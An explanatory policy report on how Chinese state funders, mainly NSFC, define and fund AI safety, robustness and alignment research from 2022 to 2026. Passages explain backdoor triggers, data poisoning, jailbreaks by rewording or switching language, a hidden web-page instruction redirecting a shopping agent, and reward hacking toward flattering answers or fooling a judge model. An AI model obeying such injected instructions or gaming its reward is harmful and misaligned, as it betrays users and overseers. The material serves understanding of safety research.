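# How Chinese state research funding shapes work on safe and trustworthy AI

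## How the state hands out research money, and its words for safety

China's central and local governments pay for much of the country's academic research on artificial intelligence (AI) and award part of that money through open competition. Each competition begins with a project guide (指南), a published call that lists the research directions a programme will fund, with budgets and conditions. Researchers write proposals that fit the guide, other researchers judge them, and the winners name the grant in the papers they publish. Some recent guides list AI safety topics: keeping models working when an attacker tampers with their inputs, making model behaviour predictable and correctable, filtering forbidden text and images, and training models to follow stated values.

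These guides are hard for outsiders to follow, partly because several bodies issue them and a 2023 reform moved programmes from one body to another. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a grant for *anquan* research may pay for work on model behaviour, network defence or the removal of forbidden content.

### The funders since the 2023 reform

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main funder of basic research. It draws mostly on the central budget and runs a large yearly round in which scientists propose their own topics, along with themed programmes with their own guides. The national key R&D programme pays for applied research in themed sections, such as industrial software or intelligent robots. The national major projects are fewer and larger, and one is on "new-generation" AI. This layout goes back to 2014,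 when the State Council (China's cabinet) began to merge hundreds of overlapping programmes into five funding channels, according to *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

In March 2023 the leadership placed a new Communist Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, above the Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry). The commission reports directly to the Politburo and is now the highest authority in science policy, as Qian explains in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023). The science ministry kept strategy, the national laboratories, the major projects and the supervision of research, but lost many other functions. According to *重新组建科学技术部* (2023), a People's Daily summary of the reform plan, planning for high-tech industry passed to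 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry). Four of the science ministry's programme offices, which manage projects day to day, moved to other bodies. Two of them, the High Technology Research and Development Center and the Administrative Center for China's Agenda 21, went to the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which stayed under the science ministry's administration.

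Sun Yutao, who studies research funding at Dalian University of Technology, predicted in Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) that the ministry would end up managing far less money. Trivium China's *MoST R&D budget cut* (2024) reports that the ministry's next R&D budget was 60% smaller than the previous year's, while total central R&D spending rose.

The key R&D programme shows how the new division of labour works. Under its current rules, the Ministry of Science and Technology and Ministry of Finance's *国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法* (2024), the science ministry gathers ideas for new sections, fixes the overall layout and checks progress at key points. A lead body (主责单位) runs each section. The Chinese Academy of Engineering leads one, and under its *国家重点研发计划“工程科学与综合交叉”重点专项管理实施细则（暂行）* it writes and publishes the guide, approves the projects and issues the final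 verdict on them. NSFC leads other sections, and under its *国家自然科学基金委员会主责国家重点研发计划重点专项管理实施细则（试行）* a programme office handles bids, review and monitoring. The industry ministry leads several more. The national major project on AI has its own project office, which writes its guides. An AI researcher may therefore answer to any of these bodies, all of which are under the same Party commission.

Provinces and large cities run similar programmes on a smaller scale. Beijing's municipal science department oversees the city's natural science foundation under the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市自然科学基金管理办法* (2024), and districts such as Haidian and Fengtai add joint funds. In Jiangsu, the provincial science and finance departments run major projects in eight fields, including AI. They choose some teams by competition and can appoint others directly, according to the Jiangsu Department of Science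 and Technology and Department of Finance's *关于印发《2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南》及组织申报项目的通知* (2026).

State-backed laboratories get much of their money from central or local government without bidding for it project by project, so their directors can start work on safety without waiting for a guide. Their staff can also compete for NSFC grants if the laboratory registers as a host institution (依托单位), the legal entity responsible for a grant.

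The guides cover only research money awarded through competition. Colvin and colleagues estimated that NSFC and the key R&D programme made up about a tenth of government spending on non-defence research in 2018, and they doubted that anyone could analyse the rest in similar detail.

### From plan to guide

The State Council's regulations on NSFC, *国家自然科学基金条例* (2024), in force since January 2025, require the foundation to follow the national plans for economic and social development and for science when it writes its guide. It must also consult universities, institutes, learned societies, government agencies and companies, and ask experts to examine the result. A topic can therefore enter the guide because a national plan names it or because scientists argue for it.

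The founding document for AI is the State Council's development plan for a new generation of AI, from July 2017. It set the goal of world leadership by 2030 and called for AI development to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The office that runs the national major project on AI still repeats two of the plan's goals at the start of its first call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. These are to make China one of the world's main centres of AI innovation and to set up a fairly complete body of AI laws and ethical norms.

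Five-Year Plans carry more weight, since they set priorities for the whole state. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), compares the plan for 2026–30 with the one before it. The 14th plan had a single short reference to faster innovation in AI safety technology. The 15th mentions AI thirty times and calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for risk management over the full life cycle of AI systems, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only concrete risks it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Most of these measures are work for regulators. As a guide to research topics, the plan offers more support for monitoring tools and deepfake detection than for the study of models that escape human control.

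The plan came out in March 2026, too late for NSFC's 2026 yearly guide. NSFC has to publish the guide at least 30 days before it starts accepting applications, and its *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026) set the main intake for 1 to 20 March. The guide's drafters did have the Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan. The full text can affect the yearly round from 2027, and special calls (专项项目) sooner, because NSFC issues those outside the round.

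### From application to acknowledgement

Suppose a computer scientist at a Chinese university wants to study how to keep an image classifier reliable when someone has altered the images. She holds a doctorate, which makes her eligible, and her university is a registered host institution. She applies in NSFC's 2026 round for a grant that starts on 1 January 2027.

In the first volume of its 2026 guide, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）*, NSFC asks every applicant to class the proposed work either as free exploration, which starts from curiosity, or as goal-oriented basic research, which starts from a need of the economy or the state. The applicant then picks an application code. Code F02 covers computer science, and *2023年度国家自然科学基金计算机科学领域项目资助情况分析及未来方向展望* reviews that field's grants. Code F06 covers artificial intelligence, and *2018~2023年国家自然科学基金人工智能学科人才项目申请及资助综述* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses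 six years of grants to individual researchers under it. Applicants should choose a four-digit sub-code where possible, and must choose a matching research direction and keywords.

The code influences which specialists review the proposal. Researchers whose subject has no code of its own have to apply under another subject's code. Her study could go to F06 as a machine learning problem or to F02 as a computer security problem, and specialists in the two fields may not value it equally.

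A researcher with a senior title may apply for and hold two projects in total across most NSFC grant types, while those without a senior title may lead only one. NSFC also counts the key R&D programme and the national major projects towards a joint limit of two for leaders of the largest projects. A proposal on safety therefore uses a place that the researcher could have given to another topic. Proposals must not contain classified or sensitive information, so secret work on AI cannot be funded this way.

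NSFC has 45 days after the deadline to check that applications meet the formal conditions, and few fail. In 2023 it rejected 1,485 of 316,982 applications (0.47%) at this check, as Hao, Yang and colleagues report in *2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请、评审与资助工作综述* (2024). At least three specialists, picked at random from the foundation's pool, then assess each remaining proposal in writing. The better-scoring proposals go to a panel, which votes. Reviewers judge scientific value, originality, social impact and feasibility. The regulations tell them to do so in line with NSFC's funding orientation, so the guide's priorities apply again during review.

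Officials have less power over the review than over the guide. The State Council forbids NSFC to reject reviewers' opinions merely because it holds a different academic view. Officials can therefore write a safety topic into the guide, but they will find it hard to save a proposal on that topic if the reviewers think it is weak. Applicants cannot appeal against a scientific judgement either, only against other kinds of error. When a special economic or social need arises, however, NSFC can speed up the process by dropping either the written review or the panel.

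If she wins, she has 20 days to turn the proposal into a project plan, and she may alter only what the reviewers' comments or the size of the grant require. After that, she needs NSFC's approval for any major change in the research. A project leader who switches direction or lowers the promised targets without permission gets a warning and a freeze on the money, and in serious cases a five-to-seven-year ban on applying. This makes it risky to win a grant for robustness and spend it on something else, though a vaguely worded plan would leave more room to do so.

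The grant holder sends NSFC a progress report each year and a completion report within 60 days of the project's end. NSFC's instructions for the completion report, *填报说明* (2024), make it the main basis for acceptance. In them, NSFC also asks her to describe and explain honest failures, which it says it tolerates. NSFC publishes the completion report in full. Her papers must carry a funding acknowledgement, and a false one counts as misconduct. Acknowledgements are the main public link between a grant and a paper, but the link is loose because authors have to name the grant but don't have to say how much of the work it paid for.

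The targeted programmes leave researchers less freedom. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *工业和信息化部关于发布国家重点研发计划“工业软件”等7个重点专项2025年度项目申报指南的通知* (2025) released guides for seven sections of the key R&D programme. It gave teams at least 50 days to bid and required each bid to cover all the research content and all the assessment targets (考核指标) of the direction it answered. Assessment targets are the measurable results a team must deliver, such as a certain accuracy on a certain test. A topic that the guide omits cannot get funding in such a programme, but it can still win funding as free exploration in NSFC's yearly round.

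The stage at which a safety topic is dropped therefore depends on the programme. In the key R&D programme and the major project on AI, this mostly happens when the lead body or project office writes the guide, while in the yearly round it mostly happens during peer review.

### What the safety words cover

*Anquan* is the widest of the terms, and funders use it in several senses within a single document. In its application rules for 2026, NSFC asks for extra paperwork when a project touches on "science and technology *anquan*", such as biological *anquan* (biosafety) or information *anquan* (information security). In the same rules, NSFC tells universities to set up *anquan* reviews so that no proposal gives away secrets. The State Council uses the word to mean national security when it instructs NSFC to support research in that field.

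One sentence in the 2026 guide of the major project on AI shows the trouble this causes. Under the heading of "scientific agents", AI programs that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results, the project office asks for agents that a larger system can schedule automatically, coordinate with one another and run with *anquan* (安全运行). This could mean that an agent keeps within its limits and never orders a dangerous experiment, which is model safety, or that no intruder can take the agent over, which is cybersecurity. An official with censorship duties could also take it to mean that the agent produces no forbidden text. The first two readings fit much better than the third, because the sentence comes just after a mention of interface protocols and operating constraints. But a team could meet the requirement under either of those two readings and call its work AI *anquan*.

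The words around *anquan* often make its meaning clear. The Beijing Municipal Government's topics for the Fengtai joint fund include one on using AI and quantum cryptography for the *anquan* protection of connected devices in oil and gas storage. This is network defence, classified under F02. A topic in the Haidian joint fund, from another call by the same government, concerns small models that recognise "content *anquan*" problems on the user's own device. It is classified under F06 and offers one million yuan over two years. A keyword search for AI and *anquan* would return both topics, but neither is about whether an AI model itself behaves safely.

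Content security (内容安全), the term in the Haidian title, means preventing, detecting or filtering text, images and video that are illegal, false or politically forbidden. It covers fraud and sexual abuse, which most countries police, and also political speech that most democracies protect. Classifiers for the two kinds of material work in much the same way, so readers can seldom tell from a project title which kind the funder has in mind.

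Controllability (可控) has two meanings. In guides on AI models, it usually refers to behaviour that people can predict, correct or keep within limits. China's industry minister used it in this sense at the legislative meetings of March 2026, when he said that AI must "remain under the control of people" (translation by aisafetychina). In industrial policy, the same word means independence from foreign suppliers, most often in the phrase "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控). A project on a "controllable" model may therefore be about the model's behaviour or about Chinese chips and software. Both concerns can appear in the same guide, since the project office for AI asks teams on every topic to favour domestic applications.

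Chinese writers on AI use "trustworthy" (可信) for some combination of reliability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness, and funding guides seldom specify which. The Fengtai fund lists a topic on "trustworthy decision-making" for managing crowds at large events and accepts applications under either F02 or F06. There the word seems to mean little more than that organisers can rely on the computer's advice.

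Robustness (鲁棒性, a transliteration of the English "robust") has the most settled meaning. It is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or chosen by an attacker. Researchers can measure it, for instance by how much a classifier's accuracy drops after someone alters the images, and the term carries little political weight. NSFC also treats robustness as a scientific problem in its own right. *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), the latest guide of its major research plan on explainable and generalizable AI, lists poor robustness first among basic weaknesses of deep learning, ahead of poor explainability and heavy dependence on data.

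## The Natural Science Foundation's plan for explainable and generalizable AI

The plan on explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法) is one of NSFC's major research plans, which run for several years and publish a new project guide each year. NSFC expects the funded teams to work as a cluster, so project leaders must follow common rules on sharing data and attend a yearly meeting. Project leaders also need a senior professional title, which excludes lecturers with doctorates who could apply in NSFC's regular yearly round.

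The plan aims to strengthen Chinese AI. In its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), NSFC says the plan should support a dominant position for China in the new round of international competition in science and technology. The plan targets the poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy data dependence of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on examples. For instance, a network may need millions of labelled pictures to learn road signs, and its designers may be unable to say why it misreads one. NSFC presents these weaknesses as obstacles to better AI and doesn't mention danger to the public.

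### Three core questions and a forerunner

NSFC sets three core scientific questions:

- How does deep learning work? Researchers should find out how results depend on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. NSFC also wants mathematical theories of what networks can represent, how well they do on new data, and whether training reaches a good solution.
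- How can researchers build explainable and generalizable methods? NSFC's answer is to combine rules with learning, so that a method is accurate without large amounts of labelled data. It also wants databases and training platforms for such methods.
- How can these methods serve science? Here NSFC asks for new physics models and algorithms, open scientific databases, and demonstrations on hard scientific problems.

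The plan's questions have stayed almost word for word the same since at least 2022, but NSFC dropped one passage. In the introduction to *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, NSFC cited poor robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, and promised to open up the "black box" of deep learning. From 2023 on, it mentioned only poor robustness in general, which could include errors on blurred photographs as well as attacks.

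The plan had a forerunner in 2020, when NSFC's information science department used the *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* to invite proposals on the theory of AI for complex objects. It offered up to one million yuan a year for one to three years, to at most ten projects. The department said nobody could explain deep neural networks, the technology behind the Go program AlphaGo. It proposed using ideas from the study of complex systems to model how processes at different scales affect one another, and building known physics into the AI model.

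One of the call's three directions was AI that is both explainable and adjustable (可调控性). Teams were to study how stable a model's behaviour remains as it evolves, and how a system can change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. This comes close to controllability, meaning predictable and correctable behaviour. However, the department's example applications were a digital model of the Earth's deep past and the cleaner use of coal and oil. The department also asked for robust models, but used the word 稳健 where the later guides use 鲁棒, so a keyword search for 鲁棒 would miss this call.

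### The theory of generalization error

Generalization error is the difference between a model's average error on its training data and on new data. Suppose a team trains an image classifier, f, on n labelled photographs. For each photograph, a loss between 0 and 1 measures how wrong f is. The training error, R̂(f), is the average loss on the n photographs. The true error, R(f), is the average loss over all photographs that the same source could produce. The generalization error is R(f) − R̂(f). The team can measure only the training error, but how well the classifier works for its users depends on the true error.

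A classical result puts a limit on it. If the team chooses f from N possible models, fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of those models satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The last term shrinks with more photographs and grows with a wider choice of models. The limit is useless for modern networks. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 32 billion possible settings, so with a million training photographs the last term comes to about 105, while the error can never exceed 1. Yet such networks often do well on new photographs. The reason must lie in something the formula ignores, such as the architecture or the way training favours some settings over others. This is why NSFC asks about hyperparameters and generalization together.

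The theories in NSFC's question on deep learning address three sources of error, which together make up the gap between a trained network and the ideal one. The network may be unable to represent the ideal function (approximation), there may be too little data to identify the best parameters (generalization), and training may stop before reaching them (optimization).

Good generalization doesn't guarantee robustness, because the limit above assumes that new photographs come from the same source as the old ones. An attacker breaks that assumption on purpose. Researchers therefore define a separate, worst-case error:

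R_rob(f) = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + d), y) ].

For each photograph x with correct label y, the attacker picks the most damaging change d whose size is within a small limit ε. A network can have a low true error and a very high worst-case error.

NSFC's requests on this subject have changed since 2022, when it asked for theory about what networks can represent and how they generalize. NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023) added the theory of robustness and stability, and its *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* kept it. The 2025 list dropped it and included puzzles of training such as "grokking", where a model suddenly does well on unseen examples long after it has mastered the training set. The list also included the detection of inputs unlike the training data, which is useful for safety.

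The theory project in *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* is even more practical. The team must explain scaling laws, the regular way models improve with size and data, and use the explanation to give advice on tuning models of at least a billion parameters. It must also design a new architecture that outperforms the standard Transformer, the design behind most language models. NSFC still funds theory, but it now wants that theory to improve performance.

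### Rules combined with learning

A neural network learns from examples, while a symbolic program follows rules that people have written down. Networks handle messy data such as photographs well, and symbolic programs are easier to check. In *迈向第三代人工智能* (Towards third-generation AI), Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) of Tsinghua University argued that neither approach alone can reach real intelligence, and that AI must combine them to become explainable, robust, safe and trustworthy. They acknowledged an NSFC grant, so researchers the foundation already funded were making this case before the plan's 2022 guide.

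One way to combine data with known rules is to add a penalty to the training loss when the network breaks a rule. The loss becomes the error on the data plus λ times the size of the violation, where λ sets how much the rule matters. For example, a model of colliding balls would be penalized for predicting collisions that create energy from nothing. The method is easy to apply, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule, especially on inputs unlike those in training.

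A stronger method builds the rule into the network. Suppose g is a rotation and the network f satisfies f(g·x) = g·f(x). Then rotating any input x rotates the output by the same angle, and the network no longer needs thousands of rotated copies of each example to learn this. In 2026 NSFC wants a team to build such symmetries into at least three kinds of network module and to outperform the original versions with a similar number of parameters.

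Researchers can also use a symbolic program to check a neural network's output. In 2025 NSFC offered a grant for combining logic with deep learning to make AI systems more reliable, mainly through automated theorem proving. The network generates the next step of a proof, and the checker accepts it only if it follows from the earlier steps, so bad guesses waste time but never end up in the finished proof.

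All of these methods need someone to state the rule first. Physics has conservation laws and mathematics has rules of inference, but nobody has written an equation for what makes a picture show a stop sign or what makes an answer harmful. The approach therefore works best in the sciences, which may be partly why NSFC applies it there. In 2022 and 2023 the foundation described combining knowledge with data as a way to overcome the problem of unexplainable networks. In 2024 it still wanted a general framework for explainable AI built from logic, knowledge and rules. By 2026 the rules were mostly physical laws and geometric symmetries. Using such rules makes a model's output more reliable but doesn't make the model much easier to understand, since a user who knows that a prediction conserves energy still doesn't know how the network arrived at it.

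### The guides of 2022 to 2026 compared

The goals have hardly moved, but the yearly lists of directions seem to drift towards AI for science, the use of AI to solve scientific problems. A count of the directions can test this. The rule here is that each numbered direction counts once, by its main aim:

- A direction counts as "robust, secure or explainable AI" if it aims to make AI models in general more robust, reliable, secure, private or explainable.
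- It counts as "science and engineering" if it aims at a problem, database or tool in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine or engineering. This includes directions that want an explainable model for one such problem, for instance chemical reactions.
- Everything else, such as new architectures, training methods or multi-agent systems, counts as "general AI".

The table shows NSFC's planned number of grants and direct costs in yuan. Fostering projects (培育项目) are small and exploratory, key support projects (重点支持项目) go to teams with results to build on, and integration projects (集成项目) combine several strands of work.

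| Year | Fostering projects | Key support projects | Integration projects | Directions | Robust, secure or explainable AI | Science and engineering | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 of 0.8m | 6–8 of 3m | none | 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2023 | 25–30 of 0.8m | 6–8 of 3m | none | 18 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 2024 | about 25 of up to 0.8m | about 6 of 3m | none | 19 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 15 of 0.4m | about 6 of 3m | about 3 of 8–12m | 17 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
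| 2026 | none | about 5 of 2m | about 4 of 3–5m | 11 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The share of directions in science and engineering rose over the period, but unevenly. It was 42% in 2022, 50% in 2023, 21% in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 64% in 2026. Some classifications are debatable. Three of the 2024 directions classed as general, on quantum machine learning, data-centred learning and open proposals, touch on science. Counting all three as science would raise that year's share to 37%, still the lowest of the five.

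The high figure for 2023 coincided with official enthusiasm for AI in science. In March of that year, the science ministry and NSFC jointly launched an initiative on AI-driven scientific research, according to *Inside China's AI for Science Strategy* from IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict. NSFC dated the plan's guide 31 March. But the 2022 guide already included the question about science, so the initiative can at most have strengthened an existing interest. In 2024, amid wide interest in language models, NSFC used the space for questions about them instead. It asked why step-by-step reasoning works in large models, how to choose training data during training, and how to train one model on text, images and other kinds of data.

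The 2026 call again included science projects, on quantum physics, tissue samples for diagnosing disease, aircraft and rocket engines, and stellarators, a type of fusion reactor. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, saw the call as part of a long-term strategy to embed AI across the sciences, according to the University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026). She also noted that the individual grants are modest. The 2026 list supports her reading, though the 2024 list shows that NSFC has not followed such a strategy consistently within this plan.

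The move away from small grants may reflect the plan's age as much as any strategy. NSFC funded many small exploratory projects in the early years, added integration projects in 2025 and dropped the small grants in 2026. It chooses integration projects for their application value and a good research base, which favours finished uses over open questions. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists 17 plans that NSFC posted together, and the other four it describes in detail all still offer small grants, called fostering projects, of about 600,000 yuan.

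This plan may be near its end. In 2026 NSFC shortened key support grants from four years to three, so they finish in December 2029, the same month as those of 2025. The grants planned over the five years total roughly 180 to 220 million yuan (25 to 31 million US dollars). In a 2025 notice inviting ideas for new plans, NSFC's interdisciplinary department set a budget of 200 million yuan and a term of eight years, from 2027 to 2034. If the plan on explainable AI began in 2022 with a similar budget and term, it has committed most of its money and will close in 2029. In that case, the 2026 list is better evidence of what NSFC wants to get from the plan than of which new AI research it would start today.

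Listing a direction in a guide also doesn't guarantee it a grant. NSFC planned six key support grants for nine directions in 2025, and five for seven in 2026. Integration projects are fewer but larger, and two of the four in 2026 are about AI in general. Measured in money, the shift toward science is probably smaller than the number of directions suggests.

### How the work on attacks and defences left the plan

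The number of directions aimed at robustness or explainability fell from three in 2022 to none in 2026, a steadier change than the rise in directions aimed at science. Also counting directions that only mention robustness or explainability gives five of 12 in 2022, eight of 18 in 2023, seven of 19 in 2024, six of 17 in 2025 and two of 11 in 2026. By this broader count, the large drop comes only in the last year.

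The strict count for 2025 depends on including the direction on logic and theorem proving, which a stricter reader could class as mathematics. That direction was also one of nine competing for six grants, so NSFC may not have funded it.

In 2022, NSFC gave work on attacks its own direction, "safe and reliable next-generation AI". It asked for models that withstand adversarial examples, data poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the training data, and backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small yellow square in the corner of an image. The direction also covered noisy data and inputs unlike those in training. That year NSFC also offered a larger key support grant for privacy, which required the team to publish anonymised data that met China's Personal Information Protection Law and reduced a model's accuracy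 by at most 1%.

In 2023 NSFC moved adversarial examples and backdoors into a direction on privacy. Most of that direction's text concerns cryptography, such as ways for several hospitals to train a model together without sharing patient records. A specialist in adversarial attacks could still apply, but the title suited a cryptographer better. In 2024 NSFC gave the subject its own direction again, "the *anquan* problems of AI", and added a request for methods to assess and rate the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models. It dropped that direction in 2025.

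Except for the 2022 privacy grant, all of this work was funded through fostering projects. NSFC halved the size of these grants in 2025, cut their number to about 15, and then ended them. A safety topic that depends on small exploratory grants will tend to lose its funding as a plan matures, whatever officials think of the topic.

The foundation's guides give no reason for the change, and work on robustness may have moved to other NSFC programmes. NYU Shanghai describes another plan, on intelligent software, with a 2026 direction on formal verification of programs that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and it gives one of the strongest guarantees of reliable behaviour in computer science. NSFC expects to make about 12 key support grants of 2.8 million yuan each under that plan. Researchers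 can also still propose robustness work in the yearly round. The 2026 guide shows that NSFC no longer requests such work under the explainable AI plan, but not whether it funds less of it overall.

### What the plan leaves out

None of the five guides has a direction on content security or on misuse, such as fraud or help with making weapons, and none covers models that deceive their users or resist correction. This is unsurprising for 2022, since applications closed that June, five months before ChatGPT was released. By 2026 the omission was deliberate, even if it only meant leaving these subjects to other programmes.

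Some of the vocabulary can mislead. In 2024 NSFC asked for research on how machine learning frameworks might interfere with, damage and control models. This most likely refers to attackers taking over a model through the software that runs it, rather than to loss of control over AI, because it appears between backdoor attacks and privacy. "Alignment" (对齐) occurs in 2024 and again in 2026, where it means matching different kinds of data, such as a microscope image and its written diagnosis.

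The closest thing to a safety project in 2026 is an integration project on world models, which predict how an environment will change when a robot or other agent acts in it. The team must study how to estimate uncertainty, plan within risk limits and cope with rare events. NSFC requires that the model's output violate physical constraints such as energy conservation at most 5% of the time, and that the complete system succeed in at least 85% of trials in at least three kinds of task, such as skilled handling of objects. It sets no limit on how often a failed trial may do harm, so a robot arm hitting a person would count the same as one dropping a cup.

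Under the same project, NSFC asks for models that diagnose and improve themselves in open environments, and in 2025 it asked for agents that learn on their own and update their models as they go. Researchers who worry about loss of control pay close attention to self-improvement, because a system that changes itself may no longer behave as it did in testing. NSFC lists these abilities as goals here but includes no research direction on how people would supervise or stop such systems. It addressed the values of language models separately, in 2023 and 2024 calls that name alignment.

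## Two Natural Science Foundation calls that name alignment, 2023 and 2024

NSFC's information sciences department offered funding for value alignment (价值观对齐) in two special calls, one published in December 2023 on generative AI and the other in November 2024 on data science and AI. Value alignment means training a language model so that its outputs follow stated human or official values.

### Six small grants in the 2023 call

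In the guide to the 2023 call, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, NSFC planned six projects of 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 US dollars) each, lasting one year from March 2024. It listed six directions:

- how large models acquire abilities such as step-by-step reasoning
- new network designs that need less computing than the Transformer
- cheaper ways to train and run large models
- value and safety alignment
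- automatic evaluation of what models generate
- specialised models for fields such as finance, education and medicine

With six grants for six directions, NSFC probably meant to fund one project in each, though it didn't promise to.

NSFC described generative AI as a possible route to general AI and named four difficulties: nobody understands where the models' abilities come from, computing is expensive, generated content isn't safe enough, and automatic evaluation is hard. Its safety concern was therefore what a model writes or draws. It also wanted models to be safe throughout their life cycle, starting with the pre-training data, but none of the six directions deals with cleaning that data.

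NSFC accepted applications for the call from 18 to 22 January 2024 and set 1 March as the start date, which left under six weeks for review. In the yearly round, researchers apply in March, and the 2024 results came out on 23 August. A short timetable suits a field that changes every few months, but it favours teams that already have a proposal ready. Hong Kong Baptist University, whose staff could apply through its Shenzhen institute, warned applicants that ethics approval alone usually takes 25 working days.

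NSFC didn't count these grants towards the limit of two projects per senior researcher, so researchers could try alignment without giving up another topic. Like the major research plan, though, the call was open only to researchers with a senior professional title.

### What "attack-resistant" alignment involves

In one sentence describing the alignment direction, NSFC asked for techniques that fit human value preferences, are "sustainable", generalize well and withstand strong attacks. It wanted stable training and aligned models that are both harmless and useful. NSFC also listed better reasoning as a goal in that sentence, so a team could combine safety work with work on capabilities.

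The standard technique at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. Engineers train a language model further on good answers that people have written.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and the engineers train a second model, the reward model r, to predict their choices. It gives every answer a score, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores two points more than B, the chance is 88%.
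3. The engineers adjust the language model to maximise its average score minus β times its distance from the model of step 1. The distance measures how far the answers have drifted, and β sets how much drift costs.

Step 3 includes the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes. Without it, the language model tends to find answers that score well but that people dislike, such as long, flattering ones. The score then rises while the answers get worse, which is one reason for wanting "stable" training.

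A model generalizes well if it keeps to its values on requests unlike those in the comparisons. A model that refuses to answer when asked in Chinese how to make a poison may answer when asked in English or in computer code. Chinese groups were testing this when NSFC's call came out or soon after. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, Tianjin University researchers studied whether value alignment carries over between languages. Shanghai AI Laboratory built a framework that turns ordinary requests into code to see whether safety training still holds.

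Resistance to attack is harder to achieve. Suppose an attacker rewords a harmful request q until the model f complies. The failure rate that matters is

H(f) = average over q of [ max over rewordings a of the chance that f complies with a(q) ].

This applies the worst-case error of image classifiers to text, but an attacker can rewrite an entire text request, so the set of possible attacks has no natural boundary. Even a low failure rate gives little protection against repeated attempts. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers usually add successful attacks to the training data, which blocks those attacks and close variants but doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse other attacks.

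NSFC left "sustainable" undefined. It could mean that the alignment survives further training, or that developers can update the alignment as values change. These goals are in tension because a model whose values resist change is also harder to correct.

A grant of 500,000 yuan can pay for only some of this work. A team couldn't train a large model from scratch, so it would have to start from one that others had released. If each human comparison cost 10 yuan, 50,000 would use up the whole grant.

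### Automatic evaluation

The evaluation direction covers six qualities of generated text: factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, harmlessness, instruction following and handling of long documents. NSFC asked for a standard and a test dataset for each. Only harmlessness is about safety, although factual accuracy also matters when people rely on a model for medical advice.

Teams need automatic evaluation because people can't read millions of answers. A common method is to have another model act as judge, but the judge's errors distort the result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. It flags 18 harmful answers and 49 harmless ones, so the harm rate seems to be 6.7% when it is really 2%. If the team has measured both error rates, it can correct the figure:

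true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction fails when the judge's error rates change, for instance because the model has learned to phrase harmful answers in ways the judge misses. Evaluation is closely tied to alignment because training a model against a faulty judge teaches it to exploit the faults.

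### Twelve directions in the 2024 call

NSFC planned to spend 35 million yuan (about 4.9 million dollars) on the 2024 call. The guide, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南*, describes a plan for 10 to 15 two-year projects averaging 2 to 3 million yuan each. Spending the full budget at that average would require at least 12 projects, or about one for each of the call's 12 directions. Four directions concern data, five concern new generative technology, and three are listed under "AI governance and safety" (人工智能治理与安全).

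NSFC used broader language about safety in 2024 than in 2023. It listed incomplete rules for governance and safety among China's weaknesses in AI, and called for a "reliable and controllable" framework for both. But the "governance" in the heading doesn't extend to law or public administration. NSFC wanted technical methods in all three directions, and applicants had to choose a main application code under F02 (computer science) or F06 (artificial intelligence). *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024), an English summary by NYU Shanghai's research office, translates *anquan* here as "security", which fits much of the text better than "safety".

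The direction on trustworthy interaction between people and AI is mostly about agents, programs in which a language model takes in information, plans and acts. NSFC wanted a way to identify and measure security and privacy risks at each of these stages and when several agents work together. For example, a shopping agent may read a web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the customer's address elsewhere. To quantify the risk, a team can run experiments to estimate the chance of each kind of failure, multiply each chance by the harm the failure would do, which someone has to judge, and add up the results.

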